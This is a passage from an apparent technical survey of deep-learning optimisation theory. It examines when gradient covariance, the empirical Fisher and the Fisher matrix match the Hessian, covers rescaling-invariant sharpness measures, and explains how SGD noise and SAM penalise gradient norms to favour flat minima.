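Zhang, Yang and Tu conclude that the approximation is invalid for any finite solution. They reason that each training input has one fixed label, so a model that matched the training distribution exactly would have to give every training label a probability of 1, which needs infinite weights. This conclusion seems too strong. H and C are averages over many examples, and they can agree even when no single prediction matches its label. In the unlucky sample above, for example, w is finite and H and C are exactly equal.

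A model can also satisfy the equality without being well-specified. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) proves that C = F = H for a calibrated model, under some further conditions and for the common losses. A model is calibrated if, among all the inputs that get the same prediction, the labels occur as often as predicted. Suppose a classifier predicts 0.6 for two equally common kinds of input whose true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7. It is calibrated, although its prediction is wrong for each kind. Its mean squared error is 0.26 for the first kind and 0.22 for the second, so the average is 0.24. This equals 0.6 × 0.4, the variance that the model predicts.

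The errors cancel only if both kinds of input have equal influence on C. The further conditions ensure this by requiring the prediction errors and the model's uncertainty to be uncorrelated with the derivatives of the network's output. If the output were more sensitive to the parameters on inputs of the 0.5 kind, C would be larger than F. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) estimates the Hessian trace from squared gradients, and justifies this by assuming a local minimum and a well-calibrated model. By Shoham and colleagues' result, this justification also requires the lack of correlation.

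### The name "empirical Fisher"

Much of the confusion arises because machine-learning papers often call C the "empirical Fisher", which suggests that it estimates F from a sample. Martens (2014) warned in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that C is generally not the Fisher matrix, and that F can approximate the Hessian in important cases where C does not.

His example has one parameter w and one data point, with loss ½w². The gradient is w, so C = w², while F = H = 1. At the minimum, C is zero but the curvature is still 1. Suppose an optimiser starts at w = 0.1 and divides the gradient by an estimate of the curvature, with step size 1. If it uses F as the estimate, it reaches the minimum in one step. If it uses C, it subtracts 0.1/0.01 = 10 and lands at w = −9.9.

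Kunstner and colleagues found that authors closer to statistics also use "empirical Fisher" for F, the matrix built from the training inputs and the model's own labels. Machine-learning papers use C so widely that some simply call it the Fisher matrix. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that this may be why others have reimplemented algorithms designed for F with C in its place. They call the name a possible "historical misnomer" and would rather describe C as the non-central second moment of the gradient. Thomas and colleagues refuse to use the name for C.

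C may still be useful for reasons unrelated to curvature. The Adam optimiser divides its steps by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which estimates the diagonal of C. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) suggests that this may work because it damps gradient noise, an explanation Kunstner and colleagues proposed earlier.

F does not take much more computation than C. For each input, one draws a random label from the model's predictions and computes the gradient, treating it as the true label. Averaging the outer products of these gradients gives an unbiased estimate of F. The label has to be random. Some programs instead use the most likely label, which in regression with squared error is the prediction itself, so every gradient is zero.

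F has a second link to the Hessian, which does not require a well-specified model. For the common losses, H equals F plus a term that multiplies each prediction error by the second derivatives of the network's output. In linear and logistic regression those second derivatives are zero, which is why H and F agreed in all the regression examples above. In a network they are not zero, but the term shrinks as the errors do, so fitting the data closely brings F towards H. In squared-error regression it also brings C towards zero, because every gradient contains the error as a factor.

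### How far apart the matrices can be

If the model is nearly right, the matrices should be nearly equal, and Thomas and colleagues make this precise. F and H average the same second derivatives, once with the model's probabilities and once with the true ones, so their difference is an average over inputs of Σ_y (q − π)∇²ℓ. Multiplying and dividing each term by √q and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the error in the probabilities from the size of the derivatives. The same argument works for F and C. The results are

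‖F − H‖² ≤ β₁χ² and ‖F − C‖² ≤ β₂χ², where χ² = E_x Σ_y (π − q)²/q.

The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. When the labels come from the model, β₁ is an upper bound on the average squared norm of ∇²ℓ, and β₂ is the corresponding bound for ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ. The chi-squared divergence χ² between the true and predicted probabilities is zero only if they agree.

For C and H, Thomas and colleagues give the bound (β₁ + β₂)χ². This holds if the loss on each example is convex, which is not generally true of neural networks. Without convexity, the triangle inequality still gives (√β₁ + √β₂)²χ², which is at most twice as large.

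In the one-parameter classifier at q = 0.99, χ² is 0.82 and β₂ can be as low as 0.0096, so F and C can differ by at most 0.0887, and they differ by 0.0882. But a large divergence does not prove that the matrices are far apart, since C equals F at q = 0.5, where χ² is 0.64.

The χ² divergence can be large even when the loss is low. The population loss exceeds its minimum by the average of log(π/q), which grows only logarithmically as q approaches zero, whereas χ² grows as 1/q. Suppose a label has a true probability of 1 in 100. If the model gives it 1 in 10,000, the loss is 0.036 above the minimum, χ² is about 1, and C is 100 times F. If the model gives it 1 in a million, the loss is only 0.082 above the minimum, but χ² is about 100 and C is 10,000 times F. Confident mistakes on a few examples are therefore enough to make C and F very different in a network whose loss is close to the minimum.

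### What follows for the trace and the top eigenvalue

Gradient variance is tr(S), so each relation between S and H supports a different claim about sharpness.

| Condition | Relation | Trace | Top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical point | C = S | tr(C) = tr(S); nothing about tr(H) | nothing about λ_max(H) |
| Linear regression, correct mean, constant noise | S = σ²H | tr(S) = σ² tr(H) | λ_max(S) = σ²λ_max(H) |
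| Well-specified model at its true parameters | S = C = F = H | tr(S) = tr(H) | λ_max(S) = λ_max(H) |

When the gradient covariance S equals the Hessian H, the mean squared norm of a minibatch gradient is tr(H)/b, so multiplying it by the batch size b gives the Hessian trace. Finding the top eigenvalue requires the full matrix S, not just its trace.

Proportionality between gradient covariance and the Hessian is enough to compare directions within one model, but comparing two models also requires the constant to be the same for both. For example, suppose one regression model has a Hessian trace of 10 and noise variance 0.1, and another has a trace of 5 and noise variance 0.4. Their gradient variances are 1 and 2, so the flatter model has the larger gradient variance.

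When S and H are close but not equal, S gives a more reliable estimate of the Hessian's top eigenvalue than of its trace. If the Frobenius norm of S − H is d, the top eigenvalues differ by at most d, but the traces can differ by as much as d√p, where p is the number of parameters, because small errors of the same sign add up along the diagonal. With a million parameters, that is 1,000 times d. The gradient variance can therefore be a poor estimate of the Hessian trace even when the two matrices are close.

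## Why the equality breaks in trained networks

Gradient covariance equals the Hessian when the model is correct and there is enough data to find its true parameters. A large network often has more parameters than training examples and fits those examples almost perfectly. The gradient variance on those examples is then close to zero, whatever the curvature.

### Zero training loss

Take a network with one output f(x, w) and the squared loss ℓᵢ = ½rᵢ², where the residual rᵢ = f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ is the error on example i. By the chain rule, the gradient on one example is rᵢ∇fᵢ, the residual times the derivative of the output. The second-moment matrix and the Hessian are therefore

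C = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ,

H = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ∇²fᵢ.

When every residual is zero, C, S and the second term of H are also zero. The first term of H, called the Gauss–Newton matrix G, contains no residuals, so it does not shrink with them. In the two-weight example from the background section, the gradient variance is therefore zero at both (1, 1) and (4, ¼), although the second point is eight times sharper.

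*Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) states the result for any differentiable, non-negative loss. If the average loss is zero, the loss on each example is zero, which is its minimum, so each example's gradient is zero. Every minibatch gradient is then zero, and SGD can never leave such a point. The paper points out that assuming S ≈ H here led *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* to predict, wrongly, that SGD will readily escape from a sharp minimum even when its training loss is zero.

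Kunstner and colleagues agree that C fits the general definition of a Gauss–Newton matrix, but they reject the defence that this makes it a curvature matrix in its own right. To build a Gauss–Newton matrix, one writes the loss as an outer function of an inner one, keeps the curvature of the outer function and drops that of the inner. The dropped part is multiplied by the slope of the outer function. If the inner function is the network's output, that slope is the residual, so a good fit makes the dropped part small. To obtain C, one has to take the predicted probability of the correct label as the inner function and −log as the outer one. The slope of −log is never zero for a probability, so the dropped part need not shrink as the fit improves.

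### The loss-times-Hessian relation

Most trained networks stop short of zero loss, and for squared loss there is an approximate relation for that case. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive it near a minimum in four steps:

1. The mean gradient is small compared with the noise, so S ≈ C.
2. Since rᵢ² = 2ℓᵢ, C equals (2/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ.
3. If the loss on an example is uncorrelated with ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and C ≈ 2L·G. They call this the decoupling approximation.
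4. The residual term of H contributes little to its largest eigenvalues, according to earlier work by Papyan. Dropping it gives G ≈ H.

The result is

S ≈ 2L·H.

In linear regression with the correct mean and constant noise, the average loss at the true parameters is σ²/2, so the relation gives S = σ²H, which matches the direct calculation in the previous section. Unlike S = H, the relation also holds at any scale of the loss, because L and H are both proportional to that scale.

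The third step is the doubtful one. When Kunstner and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, the mean squared residual was 1.5 and the Hessian trace was 2, so the relation predicts a gradient variance of 3, but the true value is 5. The largest residuals occur where x is far from zero, which is also where the output depends most on the slope.

Mori and colleagues tested the decoupling approximation on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to tell even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images. They compared the eigenvalues of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ with those of L·G at the start of training, after 50 epochs and after 500. The two distributions agreed at all three points except for extremely small eigenvalues. Comparing eigenvalues is the right check for gradient variance because the trace depends only on them, even though matrices with the same eigenvalues can have different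 eigenvectors.

They also measured tr(S) after every epoch in two larger networks trained with squared loss: a fully connected one on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. In both, tr(S) was roughly proportional to the loss late in training but not early on, because the derivatives of the output were still changing then.

Ziyin and colleagues reach the same relation from the assumption that every training example has nearly the same loss. That is stricter than decoupling and seems unlikely for a classifier with a few hard examples. Their version covers weight decay as well. At a minimum of the loss plus the penalty ½γ‖w‖², the mean gradient of the data loss is −γw instead of zero, so

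tr(S) ≈ 2L·tr(H) − γ²‖w‖²,

where L and H leave out the penalty.

### Comparing networks at equal loss

Since tr(S) ≈ 2L·tr(H), a difference in gradient variance between two networks can come from the training loss L or the Hessian trace tr(H). Suppose one network has a trace of 100 and a training loss of 0.001, and another has a trace of 20 and a loss of 0.01. Most people would call both fully trained. Their gradient variances are about 0.2 and 0.4, so the second network has twice the variance even though it is five times flatter. When the training losses are equal, the factor 2L cancels, and the ratio of the variances is the ratio of the traces. Jiang and colleagues stopped all their networks at the same training loss in their 2019 study, which has its own section below.

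Gradient variance can also mislead as a measure of sharpness within a single run. Mori and colleagues found that late in training, gradient variance fell along with the loss while the Gauss–Newton trace stayed about constant. Someone who saw only the gradient variance might have concluded that SGD was moving into a flatter region.

Dividing tr(S) by 2L is an alternative to stopping training at equal loss. It works for squared loss if the decoupling approximation is about equally accurate in each network.

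### Label noise and misspecification

Labels enter the gradient through the residual but do not appear in the Gauss–Newton matrix. In linear regression, S = σ²H at the true parameters, so multiplying the label-noise variance σ² by ten multiplies the gradient variance by ten and leaves the curvature unchanged.

The more of this noise the model has memorised, the less of it appears in the training-set gradients. Ziyin and colleagues calculate this effect for linear regression with n examples and p parameters, both large. Label noise of variance σ² contributes σ²(1 − p/n)H to the gradient covariance if n is greater than p, and nothing otherwise. With 10,000 examples and σ² = 1, the contribution is 0.9H for a model with 1,000 parameters, 0.5H for one with 5,000, and zero for any model with 10,000 or more. The model has not memorised the noise in held-out examples, so all of it remains in their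 gradients.

Misspecification also breaks the equality, because whatever the model cannot represent stays in its residuals and raises the gradient variance. In the straight-line fit, the gradient variance is 5 and the Hessian trace is 2. If the data had come from a straight line with the same noise, both would have been 2.

Networks that use the same dataset share the same label noise, so the noise changes their ranking only if they have memorised it to different degrees. Across datasets, label noise can change the ranking even if the networks have memorised it to the same degree. Memorising noisy labels also tends to make a network do worse on new data, so gradient variance on held-out examples could follow the generalisation gap for a reason unrelated to curvature.

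### Cross-entropy

With cross-entropy loss, the curvature shrinks along with the gradients. The network outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into a vector of probabilities p. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p minus a vector that has a 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere, and the matrix of second derivatives is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Both go to zero as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, but at different rates.

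With two classes, the loss depends only on z, the correct logit minus the other one. The model assigns probability ε = 1/(1 + e^z) to the wrong label. The squared gradient with respect to z is ε², the curvature is ε(1 − ε), and the loss is close to ε when ε is small.

| Logit difference z | Loss | Squared gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.0142 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.0181 | 0.00032 | 0.0177 |
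| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.00000011 | 0.00034 |

Doubling the weights of a final layer without bias terms doubles every logit but doesn't change which class the network picks. For an example that starts at z = 4, this doubling divides the curvature by about 50 and the squared gradient by almost 3,000. The derivatives of the logits with respect to earlier layers also double, which multiplies both quantities by four for those layers, but this offsets little of the fall. A network can therefore look much flatter on its training data, and have far less gradient variance, with the same error rate on test data.

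The table implies that gradient variance should fall as the square of the loss if a network fits all its examples about equally well. Mori and colleagues found this pattern at small losses when they repeated their measurements with cross-entropy, but did not explain it. In the middle of training, gradient variance was roughly proportional to the loss, though less clearly than with squared loss. They give what they call a crude argument for this proportionality. If the network still gets M examples wrong and the rest have almost no loss or gradient, both the average loss and the average squared gradient are proportional to M.

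Because of these two regimes, comparing networks at equal loss is a weaker remedy. Suppose two classifiers both have a training loss of 0.01 and output derivatives of similar size. In the first, every example has a loss of 0.01. In the second, one example in a hundred has a loss of 1 and the others have almost zero loss. The mean squared gradient with respect to z is about 40 times larger in the second classifier, but the mean curvature is about four times smaller. With cross-entropy, equal training loss is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a fair comparison.

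### Measurements on small networks

Thomas and colleagues computed H, F and C exactly in trained networks, which was possible only because the networks were tiny. They converted the images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to greyscale and shrank them to 7 by 7 pixels. Their five architectures were logistic regression, fully connected networks with one and two hidden layers, and a three-layer convolutional network with and without batch normalisation. The network with one hidden layer had 70 hidden units and a little over 4,000 parameters. They varied three further settings:

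- the learning rate, at 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001, always with momentum 0.9;
- the batch size, at 64 and 512;
- the number of training examples, at 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 50,000.

All combinations would make 450 runs. Each run lasted 750,000 steps, and the team computed the matrices every 75,000 steps. The neural networks were small, but they could fit their training sets even with random labels, as large networks can.

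On the training data, the distance between F and C eventually vanished for some models, but other models reached a low training loss with the two matrices still far apart. This agrees with the bounds in the previous section, where a few confident mistakes were enough to separate the matrices.

The team then compared the scale and direction of each pair of matrices. They measured scale by the ratio of the traces, and direction by the cosine between the matrices, treating each as a vector of its entries. At the beginning of training, H was not aligned with C or F, but all three pairs soon reached a very high cosine, far above what two random low-rank matrices would give. H and F were also close in scale, while C was larger than both. The team's summary is that C is roughly proportional to F, which is roughly equal to H.

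This result is mixed for gradient variance. C indicates the sharp directions within one network quite well, but its trace doesn't match that of H. Comparing networks by the trace of C would require the ratio of C to H to be the same in all of them, but the ratio of the traces of C and F varied between the trained models.

The cosine between S and H can also be high even when they differ substantially. In the straight-line example, it is 0.93, although S makes one of two equally sharp directions look more than twice as sharp as the other.

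C was the larger matrix, as one would expect on held-out data, where a confident mistake produces a large gradient and almost no curvature. The team did use test data when they compared H and C with the generalisation gap in these same models. On training examples that a network has fitted closely, the cross-entropy table shows the opposite order, with squared gradients well below the curvature. It is hard to tell how far any of this applies to networks with millions of parameters.

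### Rescaling the weights

The Hessian trace, which we have so far treated as the true value that gradient variance should match, itself depends on how a network scales its weights across layers. The ReLU function, commonly used between layers, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so multiplying its input by any positive number α also multiplies its output by α. In a network with weights W₁, then a ReLU, then weights W₂, multiplying W₁ by α and dividing W₂ by α therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

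In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) derived how this rescaling changes the derivatives. The rescaling divides the first layer's gradient by α and multiplies the second layer's by α. In the Hessian, it divides the first layer's block by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². Unless the Hessian at a minimum is zero, some choice of α makes its trace and top eigenvalue arbitrarily large, while the network generalises exactly as before.

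Other definitions of sharpness have similar problems. If sharpness is the largest loss increase within a fixed radius of a minimum, one can shrink the first layer until the radius reaches the point where all its weights are zero. The network's output is constant there, so the loss is high. If sharpness is instead defined by the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum, every minimum of such a network is infinitely flat. The only measure for which Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem was a version used by Keskar and colleagues, which searches only a random subspace.

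Gradient variance offers no escape from this, because rescaling changes every per-example gradient in the same way. If S₁ and S₂ are the gradient covariances of the two layers, the gradient variance becomes

tr(S₁)/α² + α²·tr(S₂).

The two-weight network shows the effect once its training labels are noisy. Suppose it has two training examples, both with input 1, and with labels 0.5 and 1.5. The best output is 1, and every choice of weights that gives this output has a training loss of 0.25.

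| Weights | Output | Hessian trace | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| (4, ¼) | 1 | 32.1 | 16.1 |
| (10, 1/10) | 1 | 200 | 100 |

The gradient variance is half the Hessian trace in every row, as S ≈ 2L·H predicts. All three networks compute the same function, so the differences in these two quantities don't reflect any difference in generalisation. A strong correlation between gradient variance and curvature across a set of networks could therefore come partly from differences in the scale of their layers.

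Dinh and colleagues go further and allow any smooth change of coordinates. At a critical point, the new Hessian is the old one multiplied on both sides by the derivative of the coordinate change, and the gradient covariance transforms in the same way. A suitable choice of coordinates can therefore make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp.

Their argument proves that badly scaled minima exist, but not that SGD ends up in them. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* could have found sharper minima after large-batch training only because the layers had different scales. *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima* (2019) tested this with a Hessian-based measure that does not change under rescaling, and still found that large-batch minima were sharper.

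Fixing the scale does not settle whether flatness causes good generalisation. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies two-layer ReLU networks and finds three situations, depending on the architecture and the data. In the first, flatness provably implies generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest models generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness also fail to generalise. In the third, some of the flattest models still generalise badly, but the algorithms find models that generalise well, so something other than flatness must be helping them.

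### Scale-corrected measures

The simplest correction is to measure sharpness relative to the size of the weights. Kodryan and colleagues did this by multiplying the minibatch gradient norm by the length of the weight vector, which cancels a change in the scale of the whole network but not one that differs between layers. In *BN-invariant Sharpness Regularizes the Training Model to Better Generalization*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) handle the scale of each neuron separately for networks with batch normalisation. They perturb the weights entering each normalised neuron in proportion to their length and average the change in loss along the sharpest such direction. Rescaling a neuron's weights then rescales the perturbation too, so the measured sharpness stays the same.

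In 2022, Jang, Lee and colleagues, in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, proposed a measure that stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Instead of measuring distance by how far the parameters move, they measure it by how much the model's predicted probabilities change, which the Fisher matrix F describes. Their information-geometric sharpness is

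IGS = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢᵀ F⁺ ∇ℓᵢ = tr(F⁺C),

where F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts F along the directions where it is not zero and ignores the rest. If a parameter is multiplied by α, its gradient is divided by α and its entry in F by α², so the two changes cancel.

IGS is a gradient statistic, since it contains C, but "sharpness" is a loose name for it because it measures the size of the gradients relative to the curvature. If the gradients stay fixed and F doubles, IGS halves. In the one-parameter classifier of the previous section, IGS is 1 for the correct model and 9.9 for the overconfident one, whose Hessian is nine times smaller. IGS closely resembles Takeuchi's information criterion, an older estimate of the generalisation gap.

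Jang and colleagues correlated several measures with the generalisation gap, which they define as test loss minus training loss. The measures included IGS, the Hessian trace, and three that stay the same when layers are rescaled: the measure from *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima*, a layer-by-layer flatness measure by Petzka and others, and the Fisher–Rao norm, wᵀFw.

| Measure | Correlation on MNIST | Correlation on CIFAR-10 |
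|---|---|---|
| IGS | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Hessian trace | 0.608 | 0.544 |
| Petzka and others | 0.570 | 0.555 |
| *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure* | 0.565 | 0.538 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.366 | 0.233 |

Invariance to rescaling seems to have helped little by itself. The measure by Petzka and others beat the plain Hessian trace only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The other two rescaling-invariant measures did worse than the trace on both datasets. This may be because networks trained in similar ways end up with similar layer scales, which leaves little to correct. The advantage of IGS may then come from the gradient matrix C in its formula rather than from its invariance.

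IGS also takes much more compute than the gradient norm or the gradient variance because it needs the pseudo-inverse of a p-by-p matrix. Jang and colleagues note that this is demanding for large networks, and they had to replace the Fisher matrix with a structured approximation when they used IGS as a training penalty on image classifiers.

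## How SGD and gradient penalties link gradient size to flatness

Gradients and curvature can be compared at a fixed parameter setting, but training also links them, because the size and variance of SGD's gradients influence which minimum it reaches. Researchers have designed training methods that keep gradients small. Experiments with these methods test whether smaller gradients during training improve test accuracy, not whether gradient size predicts the generalisation gap.

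### The penalty in a finite step

If the learning rate were infinitesimally small, gradient descent would follow a smooth path called gradient flow, on which w moves with velocity −∇L. Over a time η, the flow takes w to

w − η∇L + ½η²H∇L,

up to terms of order η³. The last term appears because the gradient changes along the way. An actual step of gradient descent uses the starting gradient throughout and ends at w − η∇L, so it differs from the flow by −½η²H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so a small extra penalty on the squared gradient norm would produce the same difference. Gradient descent therefore stays closer to the flow on the modified loss

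L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖².

*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020), by Barrett and Dherin, gives this result for full-batch gradient descent. For the loss ½w² and a learning rate of 0.1, one step multiplies w by 0.9. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies w by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the modified loss.

Smith and colleagues extended the result to SGD with shuffled batches. Within one pass over the data, SGD computes each batch's gradient after earlier batches have already moved the parameters. Averaged over all orders of the batches, these effects of one batch on another reproduce the second-order term of the flow, except that no batch comes before itself. The missing terms act as a penalty on each batch's own squared gradient norm, so the modified loss is L plus η/4 times the mean squared minibatch gradient norm. When batches are small compared with the dataset,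 the identity for that norm splits the penalty in two:

L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖² + (η/4b) tr(S).

The variance term depends on η/b, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so halving the batch size strengthens it as much as doubling the learning rate. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) finds a matching penalty for a single update. The update follows gradient flow on its batch's loss plus η/4 times that batch's squared gradient norm.

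Smith and colleagues tested this by training a Wide-ResNet, an image classifier, at a small learning rate with the penalty added to the loss. The best penalty strength was 2⁻⁶, the same as the best learning rate for ordinary SGD, as expected if a large learning rate helps because of the penalty. They also replaced each update with k smaller steps on the same minibatch, which leaves the batches as random as before but makes the predicted penalty k times weaker. Test accuracy fell, so the randomness of the batches cannot account for the whole benefit of SGD.

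The derivation assumes a small learning rate and describes the average over batch orders, not any single run. It covers only plain SGD, so *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) redid the analysis for the optimisers Adam and RMSProp.

### When the penalty favours flat minima

The implicit penalty acts on gradients, not on curvature, so it vanishes wherever a network fits every example exactly.

The two-weight network shows when the penalty does lead to flatness. Its loss on an example with label y is r², where r = w₁w₂ − y is the residual. An SGD step changes w₁ by −2ηrw₂ and w₂ by −2ηrw₁, which multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − 4η²r². Every step with a nonzero residual therefore brings w₁² and w₂² closer together, and they are equal at the flattest minima. A step with a zero residual leaves the difference unchanged. Gradient flow on the original loss would never change it.

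If this network starts at the sharp minimum (4, ¼) and the only label is 1, it stays there. If the labels are 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the residual keeps jumping between values near −½ and ½. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of one, the imbalance halves roughly every 6,000 to 7,000 steps, and the weights drift along the valley towards the flat minimum at (1, 1). The modified loss predicts the same rate of drift, because the gradient variance along this valley is half the Hessian trace.

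In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) prove a general version, in which SGD with label noise converges to a stationary point of a regularised loss. The strength of the regularisation depends on the step size and the noise. Label noise can therefore move the parameters to a flatter region over a long training run, in addition to raising gradient variance at a given point.

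### Two equally flat minima

SGD can also reject a minimum because it is unstable there, which happens only at larger learning rates. The example in Wu, Ma and E (2018), *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, has one parameter x and two training examples, with losses

f₁(x) = min(x², 0.1(x − 1)²) and f₂(x) = min(x², 1.9(x − 1)²).

The training loss is their average and has two minima, x = 0 and x = 1, both with zero loss and curvature 2. (The paper gives the curvature as 1, which is half the second derivative.) Near either minimum, full-batch gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 2η, so both are stable for learning rates up to 1.

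SGD with batches of one picks f₁ or f₂ at random. At x = 0 both have curvature 2, so the limit is still 1. At x = 1 their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, and a step multiplies the distance by either 1 − 0.2η or 1 − 3.8η. The mean squared distance therefore changes by the factor

½(1 − 0.2η)² + ½(1 − 3.8η)² = 1 − 4η + 7.24η².

This exceeds 1 when η is above 4/7.24, or about 0.55. At a learning rate of 0.7, the two multipliers are 0.86 and −1.66, and the squared distance grows by about 75% per step on average. SGD leaves x = 1 and settles at x = 0, whereas gradient descent with the same learning rate converges to whichever minimum it starts near. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sharpness*, reran the example with two forms of momentum and sharpness-aware minimisation, and all of them moved from x = 1 to x = 0.

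For one parameter and batches of one, the general condition for stability is

(1 − ηa)² + η²s² ≤ 1,

where a is the mean curvature and s is the standard deviation of the examples' curvatures, here 1.8 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0. Wu and colleagues call s the non-uniformity.

Gradient variance is related to s only away from the minimum. At a distance d from x = 1, the two gradients are 0.2d and 3.8d, so their variance is 3.24d², while at the same distance from x = 0 it is zero. The variance is also zero at both minima, so measuring it on the finished model could not show which minimum SGD would leave, and it has to be measured along the trajectory instead. The modified loss does not capture the effect either, because its penalty is zero at both points and both remain its minima at any learning rate.

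In several dimensions, where a is the top Hessian eigenvalue, stability roughly requires a ≤ 2/η and s ≤ √b/η when batches are much smaller than the dataset. Wu and colleagues tested these limits on a fully connected network for Fashion-MNIST and a small convolutional network for two classes of CIFAR-10, each trained with squared loss on 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01, full-batch training reached solutions with a non-uniformity s of about 350, while SGD with batches of four reached about 100, below its limit of 200.

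In the theory, smaller batches tighten the limit on non-uniformity but not the limit on sharpness. SGD still found flatter minima with smaller batches, apparently because sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional across the trained networks, including a 14-layer ResNet. Wu and colleagues stress that they observed this proportionality but that their theory does not explain it.

They also started SGD from a full-batch solution on Fashion-MNIST with a non-uniformity of 45.2, above the limits of 10 for a batch size of one and 20 for a batch size of four. SGD escaped in both cases, as predicted, but test accuracy hardly changed, rising from 80.0% to 80.7% and 80.4% respectively.

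### Batch size at the edge of stability

With full-batch gradient descent, the top Hessian eigenvalue typically rises during training until it reaches the stability limit 2/η, then stays close to it. Cohen and colleagues named this the edge of stability. With SGD, the eigenvalue levels off lower, and Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) derive how much lower in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*.

Let x be the displacement of the parameters along the top eigenvector, and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Each step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy), so x oscillates. Training raises the sharpness by ηα per step, while the third derivative of the loss lowers it by ½ηβx², which grows with the oscillation. These two effects balance when the mean of x² is 2α/β. Gradient noise adds η²σ² to x² at every step, where σ² is the variance of the minibatch gradient along the eigenvector. For x² to stay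 constant on average, the multiplier has to shrink x, so y must be negative. Solving for it gives

sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α).

Since σ² is proportional to 1/b, the reduction in sharpness should be too, as long as α and β do not change much with batch size.

Liao and colleagues tested this on a tanh network with two hidden layers, trained with squared loss on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The learning rate was 0.01, so the stability limit was 200. The sharpness settled at 207.8 for full-batch training, 207.4 for batches of 1,000 and 190.8 for batches of 50. On a log-log plot of the reduction in sharpness against batch size, the fitted slope was −1.27 (R² = 0.98), whereas the theory gives −1. The slope for σ² was −1.21. Part of the difference from −1 arises because batches were drawn without replacement from only 5,000 images, which would give a slope of about −1.07 over this range. In a convolutional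 network, batches of 50 reduced the sharpness much more, from 202 to 131.

These results support the dependence on batch size better than they support the full formula, whose absolute predictions are sensitive to how one measures α. The formula also uses the gradient variance along a single direction, not the trace tr(S).

More gradient noise leads to less sharpness, which is the opposite of the positive relation that makes gradient variance a stand-in for sharpness. Measuring each network's minibatch gradient variance at its own training batch size might therefore show larger variance in the flatter networks.

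### Why SAM penalises the gradient norm

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced, tries to minimise the highest loss within a radius ρ of the current parameters:

min over w of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ).

Finding the inner maximum exactly would take too long, so SAM replaces the loss by its linear approximation L(w) + ∇L·δ. The best δ then points along the gradient and has length ρ, which gives

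L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖.

SAM follows the gradient of this penalty without computing the Hessian. It computes a gradient at w, moves to w + ρ∇L/‖∇L‖, computes a second gradient there, and applies that second gradient to the original w. To first order, the second gradient is ∇L + ρH∇L/‖∇L‖, which is the gradient of L + ρ‖∇L‖. Because SAM computes two gradients per step, each step takes about twice as long as an SGD step.

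The linear approximation fails at an exact minimum, where the penalty is zero but the true loss increase is ½ρ²λ_max to second order. SAM can still avoid sharp minima because it never settles exactly at them. On the loss ½hw², it ends up jumping between two points, each at a distance ηhρ/(2 − ηh) from the minimum. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, that distance is 0.0026 for a curvature of 1 and 0.05 for a curvature of 10. The gradient norm matters because the parameters keep moving between points near the minimum where it is not zero.

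### Perturbations from single examples

In practice SAM computes the perturbation from a minibatch. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, analyse a version that splits each batch into groups of m examples and perturbs the parameters separately for each group. The formula is simplest if the perturbation is ρ times the group's gradient, without dividing by its norm. The group's perturbed gradient is then approximately the gradient of its loss plus ρ/2 times its squared gradient norm. Averaging over groups and applying the identity for the squared norm gives

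L(w) + (ρ/2)‖∇L(w)‖² + (ρ/2m) tr(S).

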